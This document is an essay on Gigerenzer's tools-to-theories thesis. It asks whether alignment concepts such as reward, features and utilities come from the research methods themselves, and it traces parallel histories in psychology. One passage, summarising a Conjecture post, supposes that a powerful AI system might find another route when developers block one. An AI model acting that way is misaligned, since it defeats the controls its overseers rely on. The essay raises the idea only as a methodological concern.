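# How research instruments shape the theories alignment researchers adopt

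## The tools-to-theories thesis and how to test it on AI alignment

The tools-to-theories thesis holds that scientific theories can come from the tools researchers use. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed it to explain a change in his own discipline. In the second half of the twentieth century, psychologists came to describe the mind as a kind of statistician and also as a kind of computer. They had recently begun using statistics and computers to handle their data, and Gigerenzer argued that they had taken these tools as a model of the mind.

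AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Many of its theories share a vocabulary with its research tools. Alignment researchers discuss whether AI systems seek reward, which features a model represents and what utilities it assigns to outcomes. Reward, features and utilities are also parts of the methods those researchers use. They may have found these things in the systems or carried them over from the methods, and the answer may well differ from one theory to the next.

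### The two claims

Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argues that scientists draw new metaphors and concepts from a tool once it has become entrenched in scientific practice. He also argues that a scientific community accepts such concepts more readily when its members already know the tool. Discovery can happen without acceptance, as when a researcher sees the analogy early but spends years failing to interest colleagues who have never worked with the tool.

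A tool, in this sense, is any method that scientists use to evaluate theories, including measuring instruments such as clocks, statistical techniques, and even standards such as logical consistency. The definition leaves out most technology. The philosopher John Searle recalled being assured in childhood that the brain was a telephone switchboard, but that comparison falls outside the thesis because psychologists never did research with switchboards. Not every research tool turns into a theory, either. In *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm (2011) list several that did not, including the weights that early experimenters asked people to compare by hand and the chronoscope they used to time reactions.

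If Gigerenzer is right, the methods scientists use to justify ideas are also a source of ideas. This goes against a common view in the philosophy of science, held by Karl Popper and others, which separated how scientists arrive at ideas from how they justify them and left the former to psychology as a matter of inspired guessing. Gigerenzer's thesis covers a group of theories in psychology from the 1950s onward, with scattered parallels in other sciences, and he did not offer it as a general account of discovery.

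### An average man and a current in the muscle

Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian, began as an astronomer. When astronomers measured a star's position many times, their results clustered around a centre in the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution. They took the centre as the star's true position and the scatter as error. Quetelet turned this method into a theory of society. He called the centre of the curve for human beings *l'homme moyen*, the average man, whom he regarded as an ideal, and he treated actual people as nature's errors around that ideal. The analogy fits badly in one respect, because a star has a true position that an observer can get wrong, but it is hard to see in what sense a tall person's height is an error.

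*Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?* (Gigerenzer, 2024) recounts how the physicists Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell read Quetelet's work while trying to understand gases. They reasoned that molecules might be like Quetelet's citizens, whose behavior was erratic individually but regular in large numbers. This idea led to statistical mechanics, one of the great successes of physics. Statistical mechanics kept the curve but dropped the idea that individuals fall short of an ideal.

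The other example comes from physiology. Gigerenzer, citing the historian Timothy Lenoir, mentions that instruments for recording electric currents led physiologists to think in terms of a "muscle current" and a "nerve current". Bechtel and Vagnino (2022), in *Figuring out what is happening*, describe what happened to the muscle current. The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond built a very sensitive galvanometer, in which current through a coil of wire turns a magnetised needle. The one he used for muscle had 4,650 windings. He laid muscles across its two pads in different positions and found that the needle moved when one pad touched the long surface of the muscle and the other a cut end. He concluded that muscles carry a current of their own.

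His student Ludimar Hermann then prepared muscles more carefully and noticed that the less he damaged them, the weaker the current became. Hermann built a device in which a falling block struck the muscle and, a moment later, briefly closed the circuit to the galvanometer. In a fresh muscle, the current grew with the time since the blow. Hermann concluded that an intact muscle has no such current, and he renamed it the injury current. Du Bois-Reymond threw him out of the laboratory. Julius Bernstein, from the same laboratory, later worked out that a healthy muscle has a voltage across the cell membrane, because charged particles are more concentrated on one side than on the other, and that a current flows only when someone breaches the membrane.

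This is a case of reification, which means treating a part or product of a method as a thing that exists in the object studied. Gigerenzer does not use the muscle current to make that point, but the history supports it. Du Bois-Reymond produced the current by the way he prepared the muscle, then attributed it to the living animal. His needle was also responding to something electrical that was there before he cut the muscle, but he described it wrongly. A critic who shows that researchers have reified a product of their method therefore still has to find out what property of the object, if any, contributed to the reading.

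### What comes along with a tool

Scientists always learn a tool, whether mathematical or physical, together with a way of using it. Gigerenzer warns that features of this practical setting can enter the new theory "Trojan horse fashion". Such an inherited assumption is a habit or simplification that passes unnoticed from the use of a tool into the theory modelled on it.

His best illustration is the significance test, which calculates how improbable a set of observations would be if some hypothesis were true. A very improbable result suggests that something is wrong, but the test doesn't show whether the fault lies with the hypothesis or the observations. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century trusted the hypothesis and threw out the observations as outliers, while psychologists in the twentieth century trusted the observations and threw out the hypothesis. When psychologists later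 used the test as a model of human reasoning, they pictured a mind that believes its data and revises its theories. A theorist with the astronomers' habits would have used the same formula to picture a mind that keeps its expectations and discards whatever doesn't fit.

In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer (2020) adds an example from economics that he admits is more controversial. In his account, finance theorists who used techniques for optimising risk against return came to think of markets as places where risks can be calculated, and overlooked uncertainty that can't be quantified.

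As Gigerenzer says, a theory isn't bad just because it came from a tool, and good ideas are too rare for anyone to be fussy about where they came from. But knowing a theory's origin helps a critic see what to question. Someone who knows that a theory of reasoning came from the significance test, for example, will think to ask whether people ever reject their data.

The philosopher David Papineau raised a more worrying problem. If the habits of a profession can lead its members to believe a theory, it is unclear how their beliefs could track the truth. Papineau answered that familiarity with a tool may be necessary but not sufficient for accepting a theory, so good experimental support may have been necessary too. Gigerenzer and Sturm find this too simple. Some of the experimental support existed only because researchers had already assumed the theory and designed their studies to suit it.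 The support between tool, theory and data can then be circular. They do not think this always happens, but they know of no general procedure for preventing it.

Nickles (2019), in *The crowbar model of method and its implications*, grants that tests may become circular when scientists let theory, data and instruments depend on each other, but holds that some of this dependence has been crucial to rapid progress. In Nickles's view, scientists who work this way get fruitful models but can no longer claim to know that the things named in them exist. Much of alignment research is in that position. A model of an AI system may predict well even if it remains open whether the system has goals or values of the sort named in the model.

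### The equipment of alignment research

Alignment is difficult largely because developers train an AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. They have to infer what the system will do in situations nobody has tried, and theories about its goals, values and abilities are supposed to support that inference.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces, and outputs a probability for every piece that could come next. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list computed at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation. Researchers with access to the network can record every activation exactly, but they cannot simply look up what the numbers represent.

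Developers usually set the weights by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad, and use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower it. They then adjust all the weights slightly in those directions and repeat the process with a fresh batch of examples, an enormous number of times.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and a person, a program or another model grades what it did. The training procedure uses this grade, a number called the reward, to update the policy, which is the rule by which the system chooses its next action or word. Actions that earned a high reward become more probable. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, and the reward may depend on whether human raters liked an answer or whether a mathematical solution was correct. Developers generally update the policy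 with a form of gradient descent, so reinforcement learning and gradient descent overlap in practice.

A sparse autoencoder is an instrument for breaking activations into parts. It is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of the network they want to study, building each activation from a few items in a long list of learned directions. Researchers then collect the passages of text for which a given direction is active and try to name what those passages share. They often call each direction a feature. Because "feature" also means a property that the studied network represents, it is easy to mistake a direction the autoencoder learned for such a property.

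A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers compare systems by their scores, which are often labeled with a property such as reasoning or coding. A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the property it is named for.

### Tools that make the system and tools that measure it

Gigerenzer studied tools that psychologists used to analyse data, such as significance tests. These tests played no part in forming the human mind, so when a psychologist described the mind as running one, the resemblance needed some other explanation. In alignment, training methods such as reinforcement learning and gradient descent help produce the system being studied, so a theory of AI behaviour modelled on them may describe a real cause.

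An account of how an AI system was trained may still not describe the finished system correctly. A potter's wheel explains why a pot is round, but the pot contains no wheel. Similarly, reward may explain why a system acts as it does even if the system has no concept of reward and doesn't want it. Anyone who infers something about the finished system from its training has to show which trace the training left in the system, and where.

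Sparse autoencoders and benchmarks are measuring tools, used to study a finished system. So are the statistical models of choice and error that some alignment researchers have borrowed from economics and statistics. The situation with these tools is close to the one Gigerenzer described. If an instrument can only return a list of separate items, the separateness could come from the network or from the instrument. Researchers do train sparse autoencoders by gradient descent, but this doesn't change the network under study. A benchmark becomes a training tool once developers use its scores as rewards, and a high score then partly reflects what they trained for.

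### Applying the thesis to alignment

Alignment researchers have worried about hidden assumptions before. In 2022 Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, called on colleagues in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* to question what their methods take for granted. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and two co-authors, who took it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. One of Shimi's examples from sociology would fit well in Gigerenzer's work. A researcher asks children to sort their play into three categories chosen in advance, then takes the result as confirmation that the categories are real.

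Shimi lists six assumptions that serve well in most science and engineering and may fail in alignment:

- the problem has known bounds;
- researchers can experiment directly on the thing they worry about;
- they can safely try, fail and try again;
- the future will resemble an average over what is possible now;
- they can study the system apart from its surroundings;
- the system will respond to a push in a straightforward way.

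The Conjecture post suggests that these assumptions might fail for AI that acts on the world very powerfully. For instance, when developers block one route to a result, such a system might find another. Readers need only consider the assumptions, not agree that they fail. However, the list concerns scientific method in general, and the post does not trace any assumption to a particular tool, such as reinforcement learning, or mention Gigerenzer.

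No published study seems to have applied the tools-to-theories thesis to alignment systematically. Applying it means arguing from the dates of papers, the wording of theories, and the design and results of experiments. Readers can check the argument with five questions. Neither the resulting verdicts nor the list of questions is Gigerenzer's, though most of the list follows from points he argues.

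1. Priority: had the tool become entrenched before the theory appeared?
2. Borrowed structure: are the parts of the theory the parts of the tool?
3. Changed data: did researchers start to collect different data because of the theory?
4. Inherited assumptions: which habits or simplifications came along from the use of the tool?
5. Independent evidence: what supports the theory without passing through the tool?

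The thesis can fail most plainly on the order of events. If a theory was in print before its authors or their colleagues had the tool, the tool did not inspire it, though familiarity with the tool may still have helped the theory spread later. Gigerenzer applied this test himself. He examined the period before psychologists adopted statistical testing, when statistical theories of the mind should have been rare and unwelcome if the thesis is right, and he dated the adoption by university courses, textbooks and the demands of journal editors. The test is harder to apply to alignment, a much younger field, because a tool and a theory may appear within a year or two of each other, sometimes from the same people, and their dates are then weak evidence about whether the tool inspired the theory.

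A detailed resemblance between a theory and a tool is much stronger evidence of borrowed structure than a loose one. Quetelet's theory resembles its tool in detail, since both the centre of the curve and the scatter around it reappear as kinds of people. When the tool is used to train a system, however, even a detailed match may not be a sign of borrowing, because training may have given the system the structure that the theory describes.

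Theories modelled on tools can lead researchers to collect useful new data. After psychologists modelled perception on a statistical test, in signal detection theory, they began to record false alarms separately from misses and could ask new questions. The danger is the circle that Gigerenzer and Sturm describe, in which researchers collect only data that the theory has already shaped. To find inherited assumptions, a critic has to look at how people use the tool day to day. The mathematics alone would not have revealed the difference between the two histories of the significance test, for example.

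Unlike the other tests, independent evidence bears on whether a theory is true, not just on where it came from, so a theory taken directly from a tool can still pass. Gigerenzer and Sturm use the atom as a model of how such evidence builds up. Chemists found that substances combine in fixed numerical proportions, the structure of solids ruled out the idea that matter is continuous, and scientists worked out how many particles a quantity of a substance contains. These findings came from different lines of work, and scientists accepted that atoms were real only after long disputes.

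Bernstein's voltage had similar support. The idea drew on the chemistry of dissolved salts and membranes, which did not depend on du Bois-Reymond's galvanometer, and it led to the prediction that the injury current should rise in proportion to temperature. Bechtel and Vagnino report that Bernstein measured the current in muscle from −2 to 36 degrees Celsius and found that it did.

In alignment, the equivalent for a measuring tool would be a second instrument built on different assumptions, or an experiment in which researchers change the supposed feature or value and correctly predict what the system does next. Training tools are harder to test, because everything about a trained system comes after its training. An argument that infers the system's goals from its training procedure cannot be its own evidence. The evidence has to come from the finished system's activations and from how it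 behaves when the training conditions no longer hold.

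## Statistical tests as a theory of perception and judgement

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether a faint sound or light is present, and it is the clearest of the cases on which Gigerenzer built his thesis. For more than a century, psychologists had explained detection by a threshold. They assumed that a person notices a stimulus only if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed amount, and can tell two stimuli apart only if their effects differ by more than another fixed amount. The psychologist Edward Titchener took these smallest noticeable differences to be the elements of the mind and counted about 44,000 of them. In the 1950s Wilson Tanner and John Swets replaced the threshold with a decision the person makes about whether the stimulus is present.

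### The observer as a statistician

The significance test, as the statistician Ronald Fisher taught it, has a single "null" hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson thought a test needed a second hypothesis to compare with the first. In their method, a researcher calculates how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, divides one probability by the other to get a likelihood ratio, and accepts one hypothesis or the other depending on whether the ratio is above or below a chosen cutoff. Rejecting the first hypothesis when it is true is a Type I error, and accepting it when it is false is a Type II error. Moving the cutoff makes one error rarer and the other more common, so the best cutoff depends on how serious each error would be.

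Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, modelled visual detection on this kind of decision, giving every part of the statistical test a counterpart in their theory. They supposed that the nervous system is noisy, so an observer has some sensation even without a stimulus, and a weak stimulus only adds to it. The observer has to judge whether a sensation came from noise alone or from noise plus a signal.

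| Neyman–Pearson test | Signal detection theory |
|---|---|
| First hypothesis | Noise alone |
| Second hypothesis | Signal plus noise |
| Data | Sensory input on one trial |
| Likelihood ratio | Weight of the sensory evidence for a signal |
| Cutoff chosen by the researcher | Criterion chosen by the observer |
| Accepting the second or the first hypothesis | Answering "yes" or "no" |
| Type I error | False alarm |
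| Type II error | Miss |

Tanner was open about the resemblance. In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, Tanner (1961) called his framework "the general model of testing statistical hypotheses", and Gigerenzer reports that Tanner's unpublished flowcharts included a drawing of a little statistician at work inside the brain. Gigerenzer and David Murray first set out the case at length in their 1987 book *Cognition as Intuitive Statistics*. In a review of the book, the psychologist Dominic Massaro called the match a "direct isomorphism".

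### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory describes each observer with two numbers instead of a single threshold. The first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average sensation from noise and the average sensation from a signal. The second is the position of the criterion. In the simplest version, both kinds of sensation follow normal distributions with the same spread, and distances are measured in standard deviations.

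Suppose the noise distribution has its centre at 0 and the signal distribution at d′. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. The false-alarm rate is the part of the noise distribution above the criterion, so the criterion lies at −z(false alarms). The hit rate is the part of the signal distribution above the criterion, so the signal's centre lies z(hits) above that point. Adding the two distances gives

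d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example about memory, where the "signal" is the familiarity of something seen before. A participant studies 25 faces and then sees them again, mixed with 25 new ones. The participant calls 21 of the old faces old, a hit rate of 84%, and 4 of the new faces old, a false-alarm rate of 16%. Since z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99, d′ is about 2. A second participant has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Since z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is again about 2, even though this participant gets only 74% of the answers right, against 84% for the first. If the theory is right, the two have equally good memories and the second is just more willing to say "old".

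Experimenters need to record false alarms as well as misses to calculate d′, and as far as Gigerenzer can tell, psychologists did not commonly collect both before they adopted statistical testing. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with a large amount of existing data, and they blamed the form of the data. This could be the start of the circle Gigerenzer and Sturm warn about, in which a theory is supported by data collected to suit it. The theory also fits any single pair of hit and false-alarm rates perfectly, because it has two adjustable parameters and only two rates to match.

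The new data could still have contradicted the theory when experimenters varied the conditions. According to the theory, a stronger signal should raise d′ without moving the criterion, while changing the rewards and penalties for different answers should move the criterion without affecting d′. Ashby and Wenger (2023) report in *Statistical Decision Theory* that thousands of applications have mostly found this pattern. A fixed threshold gives no reason to expect it, so the results support the separation between sensing and deciding that the theory took from statistics.

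The evidence for the little statistician is weaker. Ashby and Wenger show that an observer who compares the strength of a sensation with a cutoff will give the same answers as one who calculates likelihood ratios, provided that stronger sensations always favour a signal. Experiments support that condition, so we can't tell from people's answers whether the brain calculates likelihoods. There is some evidence from outside psychology for the noise. Tanner describes how the physiologist R. Fitzhugh counted nerve impulses from a cat's eye after flashes of light and could draw up a distribution of counts for each brightness, including no flash. Fitzhugh's d′ rose roughly in proportion to the added light, whereas in the Michigan experiments it rose at least as fast as the square of the added light. Tanner suggested that the human observers had been unsure when and where to expect the flash.

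Tanner thought people were imperfect statisticians. In hearing experiments, listeners' scores did not follow the curve for an ideal observer or for any observer with a fixed amount of uncertainty, so he proposed that they remembered the target tone imperfectly. To remove the need for memory, his group played a loud tone with the same pitch and timing as the target in every trial, and asked listeners whether the target had been added to it. Their performance then rose in a straight line with signal strength, as if some extra noise were the only remaining flaw. But he warned physiologists that the concept of memory here "arises from the model, not the data". A researcher who looked in the brain for each box in the flowchart would risk reifying it, as du Bois-Reymond did with the muscle current.

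### Causes by analysis of variance

In 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley published a theory of how people explain events. He modeled it on the analysis of variance, Fisher's technique for testing whether measurements differ more between experimental conditions than chance variation within those conditions would explain. Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes in much the same way. Someone who sees a friend laugh at a comedian, for instance, might consider whether other people laugh at this comedian and whether the friend laughs at every comedian. If everyone laughs at this one and the friend seldom laughs at others, the comedian is probably the cause.

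According to Gigerenzer, about 70% of experimental articles in psychology already used the analysis of variance by the time Kelley had this idea. The theory spread fast, with more than 900 references in a decade. It also changed the experiments. Researchers began to tell participants how often things happened and ask them for the cause, because an analysis of variance needs repeated observations.

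Frequencies had played no role in the earlier work of Albert Michotte and Jean Piaget. Michotte showed people moving dots and found that, with the right timing and spacing, they saw one dot launch or chase another. He thought people perceive such causes directly, without inference. Piaget distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Kelley's theory covered only the kind of cause that an experimenter can test with an analysis of variance, and it treated the perception of causes as a calculation from data.

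Kelley's case fits the thesis better than signal detection theory does in one respect, because he took a technique that his colleagues used every week. But the independent evidence for his theory looks weaker. If participants receive little more than a list of frequencies, their answers can show that they can reason from frequencies, but are weak evidence that they find causes this way when they watch one ball hit another.

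### When statistics became routine

The statistical tests of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson date from the 1920s and 1930s, but experimental psychologists made little use of them before 1940. By the early 1950s, half of the psychology departments in leading American universities required graduate students to study inferential statistics. By 1955, more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading journals used it to justify their conclusions, and Gigerenzer dates the tool's entrenchment to roughly that year.

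He then looks for statistical theories of the mind from before that date and finds one clear example. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, switched in the late 1930s to measuring perception with correlations, which express how closely two quantities vary together. In the 1940s he began to describe the perceiver as an "intuitive statistician" who unconsciously calculates correlations between uncertain cues and the objects behind them. So his theory followed a change in his methods, as the thesis predicts. Most colleagues misunderstood or rejected Brunswik's theory. Correlation belonged to a rival branch of psychology that studied differences between people, and the experimentalist Ernest Hilgard called it "an instrument of the devil". Interest in Brunswik's models revived only in the mid-1960s, after his death.

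Fritz Heider, whom Kelley credited as an inspiration, was ignored much as Brunswik was. He proposed factor analysis, another technique of the rival branch, as a model of how people reason about causes, and American experimentalists paid it no attention. Kelley replaced it with the analysis of variance, which they knew well, and found a following. Two cases are not many, and Brunswik may have been ignored either because he was early or because his audience disliked his technique. The contrast between Heider and Kelley is stronger evidence that the choice of technique mattered, because both likened the layperson to a statistician.

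The timing offers less support in the case of signal detection theory, because Tanner and Swets published in 1954, when the new methods had only just taken hold. Psychologists had also adopted a different style of testing from the one in the theory. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, quote an assessment that psychologists mostly followed Fisher in practice, never accepting the null hypothesis and disregarding the chance of missing a real effect. The observer in signal detection theory accepts "no signal" on many trials and weighs misses against false alarms, which is Neyman and Pearson's logic. Psychologists had met this logic in textbooks that mixed it with Fisher's without acknowledgement, but they seldom followed it in the laboratory.

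### One right answer

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to study errors of judgement. They argued that people often judge probabilities by mental shortcuts, such as how closely a person resembles a stereotype, which they called representativeness. They used statistics to define the correct answer, rather than to describe how people reason, as signal detection theory had. Gigerenzer thought that they had nevertheless inherited the assumption that statistics gives a single right answer to every problem. Psychologists had learned this from textbooks that merged the incompatible methods of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson without mentioning the dispute.

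His main example is the cab problem. A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. In a test under similar conditions, with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, the witness named the right colour 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

Bayes's theorem combines a prior probability, held before the witness speaks, with the reliability of the testimony. Kahneman and Tversky used the share of Blue cabs in the city as the prior:

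(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

The median answer from participants was 0.80. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people neglect base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. But someone might reasonably doubt that the share of cabs in the city is also the share of cabs in hit-and-run accidents. With no better information, that person could treat the two colours as equally likely beforehand:

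(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

In signal detection theory, the probability that the cab was Blue also depends on the witness's criterion, which is how much evidence the witness requires before saying "Blue." A witness who knows that most cabs are Green may require stronger evidence on the street than in a test with equal numbers of each color. Gigerenzer reports that the probability can range from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on how far the criterion shifts.

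The calculation shows that 0.80 is not necessarily a mistake. It doesn't show that participants had a good reason for giving that answer, and some may have just repeated the witness's accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to study how people arrived at their answers, as Gigerenzer wanted. He also pointed out psychologists' double standard, since they expected participants to use Bayes's theorem but did not use it to analyse their own data.

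### Frequencies and random draws

Gigerenzer found two more laboratory habits in this research. Psychologists treated probability as having only one meaning, and they applied statistical formulas without checking that the assumptions held. He cited experiments to show that some well-known errors shrink when researchers drop these habits.

In the Linda problem, participants read a description of a woman that suggests she is a feminist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler instead asked how many of 100 such women would fit each option, the share of people making this error fell from 77% to 27%.

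Gigerenzer and two colleagues did something similar with overconfidence. People who say they are 100% certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions are typically right about 80% of the time. The team asked participants for their confidence in each answer, as usual, but also periodically asked how many of the last batch they had got right. Between 80% and 90% of participants were no longer overconfident in these estimates, but they went straight back to being overconfident about single answers.

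In the engineer–lawyer problem, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that personality sketches had been drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times higher in the second group, but the two groups gave about the same probabilities. The sketches had not in fact been drawn at random, and only a single word of the instructions said that they had. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues had participants draw the sketches blindly from an urn themselves, the participants' judgements moved closer to Bayes's theorem than to base-rate neglect.

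### Kahneman and Tversky's answer

Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their work and overstated his results. They were mainly responding to another essay of his from 1991, on how to make cognitive illusions disappear, which used the same experiments. They noted that in the urn study, judgements for all six informative sketches still deviated from Bayes's theorem towards the stereotype, by 6.6% to 15.5%. Other researchers had found that people underweighted base rates even when they drew numbered balls from a bingo cage.

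Kahneman and Tversky had also discovered the benefit of frequencies. In a 1983 study, they asked about men who had had heart attacks, and about men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks. When they asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave a higher estimate for the second group. This fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when they also reversed the order of the questions. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

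To test this explanation, they gave three groups of Stanford students the Linda problem in frequency form, asking for estimates out of 1,000 women. In the group that estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% avoided the error. The other two groups each estimated only one category and couldn't compare the two. Their median estimates were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, so the frequency format had not helped students who saw only one category.

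Gigerenzer answered that no single student had been inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to denying that a randomised trial can show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, rightly sides with them on this point. Gigerenzer had a stronger argument in a medical example that Collins also recounts. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, about one positive result in 51 is a true case. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby posed the question in these whole numbers, 76% of participants got it right, while fewer than a quarter usually do with percentages. Kahneman and Tversky accepted the finding and again attributed it to the visibility of the groups.

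The reply refutes the claim that these errors vanish once researchers stop asking about single probabilities. It also weakens the case for an inherited statistical assumption, at least in the Linda problem, because the rule that a part cannot outnumber the whole belongs to logic. A bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller can win only if a bet that she is a bank teller wins too. Only two of the twelve biases in Kahneman and Tversky's best-known paper involved the kind of probability Gigerenzer objected to. The cab problem remains his best example, and the reply does not address the history of signal detection and attribution theory.

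Kahneman and Tversky also had some independent support for representativeness. They had asked one group to rank occupations by how well a person matched the stereotype and another to rank them by probability. The rankings were nearly identical, and knowledge of how common each occupation was had little effect. Massaro's review had repeated the complaint that saying people judge by resemblance only redescribes the fact that they ignore base rates, but the first group's ranking measures resemblance without asking anyone about probability.

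### Radar and Fechner

A different objection concerns the origin of signal detection theory. Ashby and Wenger trace its vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War, when operators had to decide, for example, whether a sonar echo was an enemy submarine. Engineers at Michigan and MIT then developed the mathematics of detecting signals in noise. Swets, Tanner and a colleague later wrote that the translation of statistical decision theory into detection theory was "motivated by problems in radar" (quoted by Xiong and Proctor).

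This seriously weakens Gigerenzer's claim about discovery. Radar was not a tool psychologists used to test their theories, and Tanner and Swets could have taken the whole scheme from the engineers without ever having analysed an experiment. The engineers had built on hypothesis testing, so a statistical tool did become a theory of detection, but most of this happened outside psychology. Gigerenzer's second claim, that familiarity with statistics helped psychologists accept the theory, could still be true, but there are other possible explanations. Xiong and Proctor point out that ideas about information and control from engineering spread widely through psychology in the same years. They also cite historians who thought it just as plausible that psychology had become ready for the analysis of variance as that the technique had changed psychology.

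Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, may have anticipated signal detection theory by a century. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, credits him with the first theory of judgement to apply the mathematics of measurement error to the way people tell stimuli apart. Fechner reasoned that random variation in sensation may be why a lighter weight sometimes feels heavier than a heavier one. In 1860 he used the rate of such mistakes to measure how far apart the two sensations were, which is much of the idea behind d′. When Gigerenzer describes how psychologists explained detection before the 1950s, he mentions Fechner only in connection with fixed thresholds and leaves out this work.

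Psychologists did not need the statistics of the 1950s to think of sensation as noisy, since Fechner had already done so. But he had taken the idea from physical scientists, who used the normal curve to handle errors in their measurements, so he looks like an earlier instance of the same pattern. His theory also had no adjustable criterion, and neither did the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons, though its mathematics was almost the same as that of signal detection theory. In the 1950s, psychologists added the weighing of one error against another, which is the part that comes from Neyman and Pearson.

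According to Ashby and Wenger, signal detection theory is still by far the dominant model in research on perception. Researchers also use it to study memory and medical diagnosis. Many of these researchers only want to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready that person is to say yes. To do this, they have to assume noise and a criterion, but they don't have to assume that the brain works like a statistician.

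## The computer as a theory of thought

From the mid-1950s, the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell argued that people think by processing information much as a computer program does, an approach psychologists came to call information-processing psychology. Gigerenzer considers it the other main case, besides statistics, of a research tool becoming a theory of the mind. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, quotes the letters and emails in which Simon commented on their account of how he arrived at the theory.

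### Radar maps and the IBM 701

The first electronic computers date from the Second World War, but they did not immediately lead to a theory of thought. Gigerenzer and Sturm point out that John von Neumann compared the computer's hardware with the nervous system, and that Alan Turing asked whether machines could think rather than whether people think like machines.

In the summer of 1954, Simon learned to program the IBM 701, IBM's first computer to store its program in memory. Later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that he got the idea from a tool rather than new data.

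Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, recalls meeting Newell in 1952 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Newell's group was simulating an Air Force early warning station to study how its crews worked, and within minutes he and Simon agreed that the way to understand decisions in organisations was to study how people handle information. To make radar pictures for the crews, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw got a primitive calculator, programmed with punched cards, to print maps with symbols for the aircraft. They learned from this that computers could do more than arithmetic. In the summer of 1954, on a drive to watch some Air Force exercises, Simon and Newell discussed simulating human problem solving on a computer. That September, Newell heard a talk about a program that learned to recognise letters, and immediately decided to study thinking by simulating it.

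So Newell and Simon were interested in people as information processors before Simon could program. Gigerenzer's claim about discovery also requires the tool to be entrenched in a scientist's practice, and Simon had been programming for a few weeks at most. They also weren't using computers to analyse data, as psychologists used statistics. Newell said he had never used one for numerical work. The radar maps fit the thesis better, because in that case they learned what the machine could do from a practical job.

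Their first program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic. It worked backwards from the theorem towards the axioms, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which steps to try. Before it ran on a machine in 1956, they tested it by having people carry out its steps. Simon's wife, children and graduate students each took a card with one subroutine or one part of the memory, and together they proved theorems without needing to understand them.

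Gigerenzer and Goldstein noticed that this had happened before. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating mathematical tables among a few mathematicians and 70 or 80 unskilled workers who only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage then modelled his mechanical computers on Prony's workforce. Computers therefore resemble a human organisation partly because Babbage copied one, but the resemblance is no evidence that a single person's mind is organised the same way.

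### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, gave the theory its most general form. They define a physical symbol system as one that contains physical patterns called symbols, expressions made up of symbols, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. In a computer, for example, a memory address designates its contents, and the machine interprets a stored instruction by executing it.

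Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could, with the right organisation, show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

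Like Tanner, they were open about what they had borrowed. They said their definition bore a strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers, and wrote of its history, "We have been led by the evolution of the computer itself." Designation, for instance, came from list processing, a programming technique in which one item in memory holds the address of another.

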